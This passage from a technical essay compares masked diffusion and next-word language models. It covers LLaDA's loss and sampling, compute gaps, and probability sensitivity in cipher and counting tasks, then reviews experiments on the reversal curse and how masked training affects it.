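
Masked diffusion models make such practice part of the original training. LLaDA, which Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, trained from scratch with 8 billion parameters, draws a new masking rate $r$ between 0 and 1 for each text and masks each token with probability $r$. Its loss is

$$L_{\text{diffusion}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{r,\tilde{\mathbf{x}}}\left[\frac{1}{r}\sum_{i\in M}\log p_\theta(x_i\mid\tilde{\mathbf{x}})\right]$$

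where $M$ is the set of masked positions, $\tilde{\mathbf{x}}$ is the masked text, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over masking rates and over choices of which tokens to mask. Apart from the varying rate and the factor $1/r$, this is BERT's loss. At a rate of 0.1 the sum covers about a tenth of the tokens, and dividing by 0.1 scales it up to the length of the whole text.

The factor also connects the loss to the probability of the text. With it, the loss for each token gives equal weight to every possible number of other masked tokens, from none to all. These cases are also equally likely when a model starts with every token masked and fills them in one at a time in random order. The loss is therefore the negative log-probability that the model gives the text when it fills it in a given order, averaged over all orders. Because the logarithm is concave, this average is at least the negative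 log-probability of the text under a model that picks its order at random. The loss is thus an upper bound on the quantity that next-word training minimises directly.

For "New York", whichever word the model predicts first adds $\log 2$ to the loss, and the other adds nothing. The loss is therefore $\log 2$, the correct value, whereas always hiding both words gives $2\log 2$.

The factor $1/r$ matters more for this interpretation than for the quality of the model. *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) omits it when training its masked diffusion models, because the loss then varies less between batches.

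LLaDA starts with a fully masked response and predicts every word at once. It keeps some of the predictions, masks the rest again, and repeats, keeping more words each time. When the masking rate goes from 1 to 0.75, for example, it keeps a quarter of the words. Nie and colleagues chose the kept words at random in their theory, but they also tried keeping the most confident predictions. After instruction training, they could also divide the response into blocks and fill those from left to right. Using fewer steps is faster but fills more words at once, so LLaDA can still write mismatched pairs such as "New Angeles".

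Its predictions can also contradict each other, since it makes at least as many as BERT does, but it can still have a proper probability for each text. Wang and colleagues describe a method that always fills the blank where the model is most confident. The choice of blank depends only on the words already in place, so multiplying the probabilities of the words as they are filled in gives a valid joint distribution. In the example with the car and the dog, filling in the colour first gives an odds ratio of 81, and filling in the object first gives 2.25. Each order defines a valid but different language model. The same method would give BERT a probability for every text of a given length, but it would depend on predictions made with nearly every word masked, which BERT has little training on.

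### How well masked diffusion models write

LLaDA showed that masked prediction can support general text generation. The comparison below is between LLaDA and Meta's LLaMA3 8B, a next-word model of the same size, before either had instruction training. All three tests require the model to write out a solution.

| Test | LLaDA 8B | LLaMA3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school mathematics problems | 70.7% | 53.1% |
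| HumanEval, short programs | 33.5% | 34.2% |
| MBPP, short programs | 38.2% | 47.4% |

Nie and colleagues suspect that LLaDA leads LLaMA3 in mathematics because of differences in their training data. LLaMA3 trained on 15 trillion tokens and LLaDA on 2.3 trillion. When they trained next-word models on LLaDA's data with the same amount of computation, the two kinds of model performed similarly overall on six tasks. Masked models also have an advantage on reversed facts.

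Vicentino (2026) found a trade-off similar to Wang and Cho's in a smaller experiment, reported in *Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models*. He trained one model of each kind on the same 50 million tokens of children's stories for the same number of steps. Of 1,000 texts from the next-word model, 99.8% began with "Once", and only 3.3% had a five-word opening that no other text shared. For the masked diffusion model, 93.4% of texts had a unique five-word opening, but its texts contained occasional grammatical errors.

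The difference in variety is smaller than those figures suggest. Self-BLEU was almost the same for the two models, at 0.341 and 0.334. Many of the diffusion model's openings were unusual because the text began in the middle of a story, and one sample reached "Once upon a time" only after several sentences of another scene. The models also had different sampling settings, and only the diffusion model had a repetition penalty. The diffusion model had 32% more parameters, and Vicentino trained each model only once. The experiment is weak evidence that masked training itself produces more varied text.

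Wang and colleagues provide much stronger evidence about how much extra computation masked training requires. They trained about 1,700 models and found that a masked diffusion model needs 17.8 times as much computation as a next-word model to predict text equally well, when the diffusion models are scored with the upper limit described above. The figure fell to 12.8 when they scored the same models by the exact probability of the text, filling the blank each model was most confident about first. Part of the apparent gap had come from scoring the models on random orders that they don't use when writing.

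They reduced the remaining gap by making the models more like next-word predictors. Their block models divide the text into short blocks, write the blocks from left to right, and use masked diffusion only within each block. The multiple was 9.6 for blocks of 32 tokens and 4.1 for blocks of 4. It fell to 7.8 and 3.0 when separate parts of the network read the finished text and filled the blanks. Accuracy on eight other language tests broadly followed the same ranking. Learning to predict words in any order seems harder than learning to predict them in a single order, which makes sense because the model has to handle many more combinations of visible and hidden words.

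When training data is scarce, however, masked diffusion models can overtake next-word models. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* reports that next-word models led at first but began to overfit as they went over the same text repeatedly, while masked diffusion models kept improving. With 100 million tokens of text, the best next-word model had made 50 passes over the data and the best diffusion model 500. Diffusion training hides different words on each pass, so the model gets new prediction tasks from the same text.

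Commercial diffusion models now compete with next-word models built for speed. Inception released Mercury 3 in October 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *Inception's Mercury 3*). The company's *Diffusion at Scale* reports that the model outperforms OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 across a range of benchmarks and writes 1,068 tokens a second. *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (Thakoor, 2026) describes an open model that refines blocks of 256 tokens in parallel and writes about 1,500 tokens a second. It began as Gemma 4, a next-word model, and its diffusion training used less than 10% as many tokens as Gemma 4's original training, so much of its ability probably comes from next-word prediction. Diffusion models can also corrupt text in ways other than masking, so these two systems are better evidence for parallel writing than for masked prediction.

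### Dividing the blame

Mixed phrases such as "New Angeles" arise when the sampler fills several blanks at once, choosing each word independently. They appear even when the model's prediction for each blank is perfect, and they disappear when the same model fills one blank at a time. The loss contributes only because it doesn't train the model to predict probabilities for combinations of hidden words, so there is no quick way to fill several blanks without risking such mixtures.

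BERT produces repetitive text when it starts from a fully masked sequence, probably because of its low masking rate in training combined with a sampler that always takes the most probable word. Wang and Cho showed that a different sampler can avoid this repetition. LLaDA, which was trained at all masking rates, can write well, but it is also far larger than BERT and had far more training data. None of these experiments retrained BERT with only the masking rate changed, so the size of that effect is unknown.

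The contradictions between a masked language model's predictions come from the loss, which never requires them to agree. These contradictions make Gibbs sampling unreliable, but they do not prevent the model from writing well, because filling in the masked tokens in an order set by a fixed rule still gives a valid distribution.

Poor writing is therefore a weakness of BERT's version of masked prediction and of how people sampled from it, not of masked prediction in general. The general objective does have a lasting disadvantage, because it needs more computation when fresh text is plentiful. But the figure of 12.8 is not purely an effect of the loss, since the next-word models also had the left-to-right restriction in their architecture.

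## Why next-word predictors do better when the right answer is probable

Next-word training gives a model a consistent probability for every text, which BERT lacks. These probabilities help the model write, but they can cause errors on tasks where the answer doesn't depend on how common a text is, such as decoding a cipher, counting a list or joining the first letters of several words. Each of these tasks has one right answer, which a few lines of code could find. McCoy and colleagues predicted that models would show *probability sensitivity* even here, meaning that they would be more accurate when the right answer is probable text and, to a lesser extent, when the input is. They also predicted that models would do better on tasks that are common in the training data, because the models have been trained more on those tasks.

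### How a prior can outweigh the evidence

In the argument from Bayes' rule, an answer's probability depends on how well it fits the prompt and on its *prior*, which is how probable it is as text regardless of the prompt. A strong prior can outweigh a poor fit. For example, McCoy and colleagues gave GPT-4 a sentence encoded with rot-13, a cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places along in the alphabet. The original sentence said that some names "were chanted for security reasons", but GPT-4 decoded "chanted" as "changed", which is more probable in that context.

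To see how this could happen, suppose a model decodes a single letter correctly 99% of the time and divides the other 1% evenly among the 25 wrong letters, so that each gets 0.04%. Suppose also that "changed" is 5,000 times as common as "chanted" in sentences like this one. (These figures are invented.) The two words differ only in their fifth letter, so the other letters cancel out:

$$\frac{P(\text{changed}\mid\text{code})}{P(\text{chanted}\mid\text{code})}=5000\times\frac{0.0004}{0.99}\approx 2.0$$

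The model gives "changed" a probability of about two thirds, even though it read the letter correctly and its readings are 99% reliable. If it made a tenth as many errors, "chanted" would be about five times as probable as "changed". If it made no errors, the prior would have no effect.

On ordinary text, choosing "changed" would be the better decision. Out of 5,001 such sentences, 5,000 contain "changed" and one contains "chanted". The model would misread the g as a t in about two of the 5,000, so when the letters appear to spell "chanted", "changed" is correct about two times out of three. The prior raises accuracy on ordinary text and lowers it on a test made of unusual sentences. McCoy and colleagues point out that the same bias is useful for correcting typing errors.

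They use Bayes' rule to describe the problem a language model has to solve. They expect the model's behaviour to resemble a solution however it computes its answers, and they do not claim that it multiplies a prior by a likelihood internally.

*Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), the later version of the study, derives the predictions about tasks and inputs from the same equation. A model trained on few examples of a task has a less reliable estimate of how inputs relate to answers, so the prior counts for more. In the example above, a model that decoded half of all letters correctly would favour the right letter over any particular wrong one by just 25 to 1. Rare inputs can cause the same problem, but less often, because neural networks can usually apply what they have learned to new inputs of a familiar kind.

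### Probable and improbable answers

McCoy and colleagues tested these predictions on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, taking the most probable token at every step. For tasks involving sentences, they used three sets of 100 sentences. The most probable set came from a news site. For the second set, they replaced some of the words with grammatical but unlikely ones, which turned "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" into "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?". For the least probable set, they shuffled the words in the second set's sentences. They used GPT-2, an earlier next-word model, to confirm that the sets differed in probability.

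The table shows GPT-4's accuracy when the right answer came from the most probable set and when it came from the least probable set. Pig Latin is a children's code that moves a word's opening consonants to the end and adds "ay".

| Task | Probable answer | Improbable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Decode rot-13 | 51% | 13% |
| Put a reversed list of words back in order | 97% | 53% |
| Translate Pig Latin into English | 83% | 28% |
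| Swap each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it | 83% | 2% |
| Join the first letters of seven words | 76% | 67% |

The largest gap, in the word-swapping task, is hard to interpret because the input and answer contain the same words in nearly the same order, so their probabilities rise and fall together. Further experiments suggested that the answer's probability mattered more than the input's. The acronym task has the smallest gap but better controls. Every answer was a real seven-letter word that the models represent as two tokens, and the input words were equally common whether the answer was a common word like "stopped" or a rare one like "gamelin". With 1,000 examples per condition, the effect was clearly not due to chance. It was larger for GPT-3.5, whose accuracy fell from 39% on common answers to 18% on rare ones.

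The 2024 version added Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0. Across five models and five tasks, the probability of the answer had a significant effect in all but two cases. The exceptions were Gemini 1.0, which decoded no rot-13 messages, and Claude 3, which formed acronyms about equally well whether the answers were common or rare.

The models' errors are more informative than their accuracy. If models did worse on rare answers only because they had less practice with them, their errors could go in any direction, whereas a prior should pull them towards more probable text. To test this, McCoy and colleagues changed one word in each probable sentence to a similar but implausible one, such as "own" to "owl", and encoded the result in rot-13. Both models produced the plausible word more often than the correct one. Changing "changed" to "chanted" is a slightly weaker test, because rot-13 turns t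 into g. A model could therefore write "changed" just by failing to decode that letter, but the same mistake can't turn "owl" into "own".

GPT-4's answers had little to do with the message when it had barely learned the cipher. With a shift of 10, its answers were an average of 68 single-character edits away from the correct ones, compared with 3 for a shift of 13 (rot-13). Many of the shift-10 answers were famous quotations. For example, GPT-4 decoded a sentence about a doctor of humanities as the opening of Hamlet's soliloquy. One would expect this from a model with a strong prior and almost no usable evidence.

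Other errors do not fit a fixed prior over sentences. GPT-4 once wrote "decryption" where the message had "decision", a far more common word. The prompt was about ciphers, which made words like "decryption" more probable. The relevant prior therefore depends on the surrounding text, and GPT-2's probability for an isolated sentence is only a rough measure of it.

Counting shows the same effect. McCoy and colleagues gave the models lists of 1 to 100 items, with 30 lists of each length. Longer lists are harder to count, but a number's frequency on the web predicted accuracy better than its size did. When GPT-4 counted words, its accuracy had a correlation of 0.84 with frequency and 0.70 with size. The models were also more accurate when the answer was a common number than when it was a rarer number within two of it, so size alone cannot explain the result. In the 2024 version, accuracy often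 jumped at multiples of ten. Frequency was a better predictor than size for all of the five models except Llama 3.

### Common and rare versions of a task

To test the effect of practice, McCoy and colleagues compared common tasks with rare ones of about the same difficulty. These are GPT-4's results:

| Common task | Accuracy | Rare task | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Join the first letters of words | 76% | Join the second letters | 3% |
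| Multiply by 9/5 and add 32 | 33% | Multiply by 7/5 and add 31 | 0% |
| Sort words alphabetically | 80% | Sort words in reverse | 32% |
| Translate into Pig Latin | 39% | Do the same, but add "uv" instead of "ay" | 13% |

The common formula converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, so web pages contain many examples of it. GPT-4 sorted numbers about equally well in ascending order (82%) and descending order (80%), so the gap in alphabetical sorting does not seem to arise only because reverse order is harder. Web text mentions ascending and descending order about equally often, but it mentions alphabetical order 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order.

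The most striking result came from shift ciphers, which GPT-4 decoded far more accurately when the shift was common on the web. Of the 25 possible shifts, the three most common are 1, 3 and 13. GPT-4 decoded 82% of messages with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, but only 2% with a shift of 2. It scored at least 50% on the three common shifts and below 3% on all the others. A shift of 2 should be about as hard as a shift of 1 or 3, so difficulty can't explain the gap. Frequency doesn't explain everything either, because a shift of 13 was by far the most common in the web sample, yet GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3. Claude 3 could decode some rare shifts, so it had apparently learned a more general method, but its accuracy still jumped at 13.

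These results are weaker evidence about the training objective than the results on answer probability, because almost any system that learns from examples will be better at tasks it has seen more often.

### Probable and improbable inputs

As predicted, the probability of the input usually had little effect. GPT-4 correctly encoded 21% of probable sentences in rot-13 and 11% of the least probable ones, but its accuracy did not vary significantly with input probability when it reversed words, translated into Pig Latin or formed acronyms. The exception was when McCoy and colleagues asked for the birthdays of public figures, which cannot be worked out from the input alone. GPT-4 was right for 99% of the people mentioned most often online and 23% of those mentioned least.

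Encoding and decoding are the same operation in rot-13, because the alphabet has 26 letters and shifting by 13 twice returns every letter to where it started. The two tasks differ only in whether the ordinary English is the input or the answer. GPT-4 scored 51% when the answer was English and 21% when it was the coded text. If anything, encoding should be easier, because it involves counting forwards through the alphabet instead of backwards.

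### What reasoning training changed

All these experiments asked for an answer directly. GPT-4 decoded messages much better when it could work through them letter by letter, but it still did better on common shifts and probable sentences. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) separates three influences on this step-by-step decoding. Accuracy generally fell as the shift grew, which fits a procedure that can go wrong at each step. It jumped at a shift of 13, a sign of memorisation, and was higher when the answer was probable. A model can therefore follow a real procedure and still be biased towards probable answers.

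OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview was more accurate overall but still did much better on ciphers when the answer was probable. It also tended to use more *thinking tokens*, the text it produces while working towards an answer, when the right answer was improbable. McCoy and colleagues found this in all four tasks where they tested for it.

At first, o1-preview did about equally well on common and rare tasks. Because nearly perfect scores can hide a difference, McCoy and colleagues made two of the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1-preview was better at sorting the list in alphabetical order than in reverse. It decoded shift ciphers with shifts of 12 and 13 about equally well when the messages were probable sentences, but did worse with the rarer shift of 12 when they weren't.

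### Newer models

*Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (Musawi and Lu, 2025) extended part of this work, on a smaller scale, to models available in late 2024 and early 2025. It tested several models on 25 texts made of English words and 25 made of nonsense words. Only OpenAI's GPT-4o had much success. The table gives GPT-4o's accuracy when it was allowed to explain its working.

| Task | Words | Shift 3 | Shift 6 | Shift 9 |
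|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding | English | 100% | 80% | 68% |
| Decoding | Nonsense | 28% | 40% | 32% |
| Encoding | English | 64% | 0% | 0% |
| Encoding | Nonsense | 4% | 0% | 4% |

Musawi and Lu suspect that GPT-4o had memorised the coded forms of common words. This is a good explanation for its results when encoding with a shift of 3, where the answer is gibberish in both cases and only the input differs. It is less convincing for decoding with shifts of 6 and 9, which are rare on the web. A prior in favour of English words would produce the same gap there without any memorised pairs.

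The accuracy of individual letters also fits a prior that favors probable text. Averaged over four shifts, GPT-4o got the first letter of a text right more often for nonsense (96%) than for English (92%). By the third letter, it was right 72% of the time for nonsense and 84% for English. Knowing English helps more once a word has begun, because the first letters narrow down what can follow. But these averages combine encoding with decoding, and GPT-4o wrote out its letter-by-letter working only when decoding, so they are suggestive at best.

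Two reasoning models showed a different symptom. Alibaba's QwQ-32B often doubted its decoded text because the text was not English, and ran out of tokens before giving an answer. DeepSeek-R1 had similar doubts about the one nonsense message that Musawi and Lu gave it to decode, but it got the answer right. It failed all five times they asked it to encode the same text. Four of the five wrong answers included two adjacent letters in the wrong order, which could be a copying error rather than the effect of a prior.

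No one appears to have published a repeat of McCoy and colleagues' tests on the leading models of 2025 or 2026. The closest studies measure other things. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet on tasks with one correct answer, such as replacing letters and adding numbers. Accuracy stayed high for short answers and dropped sharply beyond a certain length, but the study doesn't compare probable answers with improbable ones. *CipherBank* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1 and other models made many errors on names in two of its ciphers. Names are hard to guess from context, so a bias toward probable words might explain the errors, but the ciphers themselves were also difficult.

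The advantage on common tasks shrank between GPT-4 and o1-preview, but both models did better when the right answer was probable. The size of both effects in current models is unknown. Repeating the original tests might not reveal it, because current models would probably get nearly everything right, especially if they could write and run a program. Longer messages would produce more errors to compare, and counting thinking tokens could show which cases took more computation even where accuracy was perfect.

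### Measuring a prior directly

The Bayesian explanation would be stronger if someone could measure a model's prior separately and use it to predict the model's errors. Cheng, Griffiths and Snell took a step towards this in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models by Inferring Prior Distributions* (November 2026). They gave three small models random strings of letters and asked which shift, from 0 to 25, had produced each one. A random string doesn't favour any shift, so a systematic preference must come from the model.

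They recorded the probability that the model gave each shift and expressed it as a log-ratio against one reference shift. Their equation treats the log-ratios $y_i$ for string $i$ as the sum of a fixed prior $u$, the evidence in the string $\delta_i$, and noise. Here $\delta_i$ is zero, and the best estimate of the prior from $m$ strings simplifies to

$$\hat{u}=\frac{1}{m+\lambda}\sum_{i=1}^{m}y_i$$

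where $\lambda$ is a constant that pulls the estimate slightly towards equal preference for all shifts. The inferred prior is thus essentially the model's average answer when it has nothing to go on.

All three models gave some shifts more probability than others. Google's two Gemma 3 models favoured small shifts, and the larger one, with 4 billion parameters, strongly favoured one particular shift. Cheng and colleagues suggest that this might reflect Caesar's shift of 3. Meta's Llama 3.2, with 3 billion parameters, spread its probability more widely and gave more of it to large shifts.

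This prior covers shift sizes rather than decoded sentences, so it relates more closely to the results for common and rare ciphers than to "changed" and "chanted". The models might favour certain shifts only because those numbers are common in text generally. Asking the same models to choose a number from 0 to 25 for some other purpose would test this. Cheng and colleagues didn't check whether the prior predicts mistakes on real coded messages, which give evidence about the shift, and they list such cases as future work. Like McCoy and colleagues, they do not assume that the models carry out Bayesian inference.

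Estimates of a model's prior can also depend on the method used. Another method is to ask a model a question repeatedly, building each new prompt from its previous answer, and treat the answers it settles into as its prior. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) found that this can fail when a model nearly always gives its most probable answer instead of sampling. On a coin-flipping task, the answers of OpenAI's GPT-4o mini depended on where the sequence started, so they did not reveal a single prior. Cheng and colleagues avoided this problem by reading the probabilities directly.

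### Whether the effect is autoregressive

McCoy and colleagues named these effects "embers of autoregression", although the argument from Bayes' rule does not depend on reading from left to right. They acknowledge this in the 2024 version, where they expect any system that models the distribution of text to be sensitive to the probability of word sequences. They leave other objectives to future work.

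The loss of a masked diffusion model amounts to the next-word loss averaged over every order in which the words could be predicted, as *Esoteric Language Models* (2025) notes. Left-to-right is one of those orders, so masked diffusion models and next-word models learn roughly the same probabilities. They differ in the order in which they build up a text.

McCoy and colleagues' materials contain a small piece of evidence that a masked model has the kind of prior this argument needs. They used RoBERTa, a masked model, to find the unlikely words for their second set of sentences, then used GPT-2, a next-word model, to confirm that the resulting sentences were less probable. Text that was unlikely under one model was therefore also unlikely under the other, despite their different training objectives. This doesn't establish that a masked model's prior would override the evidence in a coded message.

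The order of writing could still change the size of the effect. If a masked model decoding the sentence about names fills in the words it is most confident about first, it might write "for security reasons" before the fifth letter of "chanted". Those words could make "changed" even more probable, so reading and writing in both directions might strengthen the prior.

Another failure that McCoy and colleagues discuss depends more directly on the order in which the model writes. They told GPT-4 that a pen and a pencil cost $2.50 together and that the pen cost $2 less than the pencil. When it had to answer before explaining, it said the pen cost $1.25. It then correctly worked out that the pencil cost $2.25, but when it subtracted $2, it wrote $1.25 again. When it explained first, it got the right answer, $0.25. A next-word model can't change what it has already written, while a sampler that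 revises earlier words, like the one Wang and Cho used with BERT, could.

Unlike a next-word predictor, an ideal CLIP would have no prior in favour of ordinary captions. As with the idealised contrastive learners discussed earlier, its best possible score for an image and a caption is $\log\,[p(c\mid I)/p(c)]$ plus a constant, which reflects how much more often the two occur together than they would by chance. Dividing by $p(c)$ removes the advantage a caption gets from being common. A real CLIP can still do better on familiar combinations because it has seen more examples of them. If this is right, the prior comes from training on the probability of text, while models trained on any of the three objectives benefit from seeing more examples.

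No one appears to have published a test of probability sensitivity in masked or diffusion language models. Existing models could be used for a first test, but each has drawbacks. LLaDA and LLaMA3 8B are the same size but were trained on different data. They may also be too weak for ciphers, since the closely related LLaMA 3.1 8B decoded and encoded nothing correctly in Musawi and Lu's main tests. Reversing lists of words would therefore be a better task. DiffusionGemma is less useful because it started as a next-word model and could have kept the prior it learned then.

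A decisive experiment would need to train new models:

1. Train a next-word model and a masked diffusion model on the same text until they predict it equally well. Keep the architecture the same, apart from the restriction to earlier words. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* trained comparable pairs, though on limited amounts of text.
2. Train both further on coded messages that decode to ordinary sentences, until they are equally accurate on new messages of this kind.
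3. Test them on messages that decode to probable, unlikely and shuffled sentences. The masked model should fill in one token at a time, so that it does not also make the errors that come from filling several blanks at once.

If accuracy fell by about the same amount in both models as the answers became less probable, and both made errors like "own" for "owl", the effect would be caused by training on the probability of text, and it would be wrong to call it "autoregressive". If only the next-word model's accuracy fell, that label would be right. If accuracy fell in both models but less in one, that would mean the order in which a model predicts words affects how strong the prior is but doesn't create it.

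Changing the second step would test the Bayesian explanation. If the coded messages in training decoded to random strings instead of sentences, improbable answers would become normal for that task. The prior should then lose most of its influence in both models, even though neither model's loss function had changed.

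## Facts learned in one direction only

Researchers have already run much of the experiment for reversal failure that is still missing for probability sensitivity. They can keep a model's training text the same, change which words it has to predict, and see whether the failure goes away.

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) named the failure in *The Reversal Curse*. They invented celebrities and fine-tuned GPT-3 on sentences about them, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Each fact appeared in 30 wordings, all with the name and description in the same order. When the name came first in training, the largest GPT-3 supplied the description from the name in 50.0% of tests but never supplied the name from the description. When the description came first, it supplied the name from the description in 96.7% of tests and the description from the name in 0.1%.

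The right name was no more probable than a random name from the same dataset at any of the four model sizes, which ranged from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The training data also described other celebrities in both orders, which could have taught the models that such facts are reversible, but this didn't help.

Something similar seems to happen with facts about real people. When asked to name a parent of each of 1,000 celebrities, GPT-4 answered correctly 79% of the time, but when given the parent, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time. For instance, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. This is weaker evidence, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order occurred in GPT-4's training data.

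Models can easily reverse a fact when the original statement is in the prompt. *Latent learning* (2025) treats reversal failure as one case of a broader pattern in which a model learns from a text only what helps with the current task. It suggests retrieving the original text and putting it in the prompt when a new question depends on it.

### Why predicting B does not teach A

Suppose a text consists only of A followed by B. Its next-word loss is

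$$-\log p_\theta(A)-\log p_\theta(B\mid A)$$

Answering a question that gives B and asks for A depends on the probability of A after B, which isn't in this sum. Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Factorization Curse* that the joint probability of A and B can be split in either order, since $p(A)\,p(B\mid A)=p(B)\,p(A\mid B)$. But a next-word model can't use a later word to predict an earlier one, so it has to treat "B is …" as the start of a different text, one it hasn't trained on. Someone with a list of names could still find the answer by checking which name gives the description the highest probability, but the model doesn't do this search when it answers.

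Berglund and colleagues suggest that a training step on "A is B" may change the model's weights so that its representation of A contains information about B. The gradient depends only on the current prediction, not on questions the model might get later, so the step may not add information about A to the representation of B, even though that would make sense.

*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* describes this one-way learning precisely for a one-layer model. Let $Y_{A,B}$ be the weight that determines how strongly a visible B supports A as the answer. Next-word training on "A is B" raises $Y_{B,A}$, because A is visible when the model predicts B. The gradient for $Y_{A,B}$ is exactly zero, because B is not yet visible when the model predicts it.

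### Changing which words the model predicts

Kitouni and colleagues trained models on made-up pairs of keys and values, each several tokens long. They then asked the models for the value given the key (forward) or the key given the value (backward).

| Training | Forward | Backward |
|---|---|---|
| Next-word | 100% | 0% |
| Next-word, also on text with its tokens reversed | 100% | 0% |
| Masked, 15% of tokens | 21% | 22% |
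| Masked, every rate from 0 to 1 | 100% | 100% |

Reversing the tokens failed because it also reverses the tokens within each key, so the model never learns to write a key in its normal order after seeing the value. Masking at a low fixed rate did badly in both directions, partly because it rarely hides a whole key or value. Masking at every rate, which is how masked diffusion models train, solved the task. Kitouni and colleagues mainly used a different architecture for each objective, but got consistent results with one architecture for all of them.

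The benefit was smaller on more realistic text. When the models had to recall a person's name from a birth date in 10,000 invented biographies, masking at every rate raised accuracy from 0% to 68%. On questions about Wikipedia passages, it raised backward accuracy only from 4.3% to 7.9%. Forward accuracy on those questions was 11%, compared with 14% for next-word training.

Coda-Forno and colleagues looked more closely at which predictions matter. They write a fact as "A > B" and its reverse as "B < A", and call A the source. They used four datasets:

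- **Simple Reversal** has 20,000 facts of three tokens each, built from 1,000 entities and 20 relations.
- **Nonsense** has 100 comparisons between invented things, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon".
- **Celebrity** has invented people like those of Berglund and colleagues.
- **Semantic Structure** has a hierarchy of 110 invented categories, with facts such as "gruds are a type of abmes".

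In each dataset, the models saw some facts in both directions, so they could learn that the relations were reversible. The test facts appeared only in the forward direction. In Simple Reversal, for example, 19,800 facts appeared both ways and 200 appeared one way.

Models trained to predict the next word scored near 0% on the reversed test facts in all four datasets. The table shows the results of masking on the three datasets where Coda-Forno and colleagues could also test the effect of never hiding the source.

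| Training | Simple Reversal | Nonsense | Celebrity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked model | 100% | 60.2% | 86.4% |
| Next-word model with a masked copy | 99.5% | 16.7% | 45.0% |
| Source never hidden | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The masked and next-word models differ in more than their training objective. On Simple Reversal, both were trained from scratch, but the masked model could attend to words on both sides, while the next-word model could attend only to earlier words. On the other datasets, the models were BERT and Gemma, which also differ in size and earlier training.

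The middle row helps separate the effect of attention from the effect of prediction. In this method, the model reads "… > B", with A hidden, followed by the full fact "A > B", and the loss is computed only on the full fact. The model still reads from left to right and predicts the next word, but it has to produce A after seeing B. This was enough for almost perfect accuracy on Simple Reversal, so attention to both sides isn't necessary. The comparison on the other two datasets is less clean because this method used the instruction-trained version of Gemma, while ordinary next-word training used the base version.

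The last row is the strongest evidence that it matters what the model is trained to predict. When A is always visible in the masked copy, the model can copy A as it writes the full fact, and reversal accuracy falls to 0%. In this setup, writing A during training is therefore not enough to learn the reversal, and the model must sometimes infer A from B.

Coda-Forno and colleagues also produced the opposite failure. They trained a masked model on "A > B" without ever hiding B, then asked it to complete "A > …". It scored 0%, even though every training example had shown B after A.

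Predicting the source isn't always enough, however. On Simple Reversal, the ordinary masked model succeeded reliably only if training at least sometimes hid both the source and the target.

### Next-word models that can reverse facts

Changing the training data can also add the missing prediction, without changing the formula for the loss. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained next-word models on text in both its original and reversed order, keeping chosen pieces such as names intact. The reversed text made the models predict A after B, and they did far better on reversal tasks.

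In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) taught a model to answer some reversed questions without training it on any reversed facts. They trained a one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 on 100 invented couples. The training data stated that Alice's husband is Bob, and also that the wife of Alice's husband is Alice and that the name of Bob is Bob. The two added statements give no new information about who is married to whom, but they raised accuracy on questions like "The wife of Bob is?" from zero to about 50%.

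They explain this with a one-layer model. Training on such statements determines the weights from A to B, from A to A and from B to B. Gradient descent favours the simplest set of weights that fits all three, and in this set the weight from B to A is also positive. In practice the method was fragile. Accuracy was nearly 100% when the names were one-token numbers but only 10% for three-token names, and the model also learned the shortcut of answering that Bob's wife is Bob. Even so, new data partly removed the failure while the loss stayed the same, which is evidence that the loss is not the only cause.

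Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, found that ordinary next-word transformers can learn to reverse facts if each entity has its own single vector. These models averaged between 0.81 and 0.98 on a scale where a correct answer scores 1 if ranked first, 1/2 if ranked second, and so on. When the entities had two-token names that partly overlapped, accuracy was 0%. Wang and Sun suggest that the network represents an entity differently when reading its name than when predicting it, and that learning about one entity interferes with learning about others with similar names.

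Single vectors can't be the whole explanation, because entities in Simple Reversal are also single tokens, and next-word training still failed there. Wang and Sun trained for three million steps and reported the best result during training, which may account for some of the difference. If so, models can learn reversal through next-word training, but with difficulty.

### Two entries instead of one fact

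A masked model that answers in both directions might have stored one fact that it can use either way, or two separate facts. Coda-Forno and colleagues compared the model's internal state just before it answers "A > …" with its state just before it answers "B < …". If the model stored a single fact, one might expect these states to be more alike than the states for unrelated facts, but they were about as far apart.

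To test whether the two states were still related in a consistent way, Coda-Forno and colleagues subtracted the state for each reversed fact from the state for the original. They then trained a linear probe to tell these differences from differences between other pairs of facts. For the next-word model with masked copies, the probe couldn't tell reversals from pairs of unrelated facts. For the masked model, it mainly failed to tell them from pairs with the same source. They conclude that both models probably store the two directions as separate entries.

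This evidence is only suggestive. The two states lead to different answers, B in one case and A in the other, so they could differ even if both drew on the same stored fact. The measurements also conflict on how the models organise facts. Measured by distance, facts with the same source cluster more strongly in the next-word model with masked copies, but Coda-Forno and colleagues interpret the probes as showing stronger organisation by entity in the masked model.

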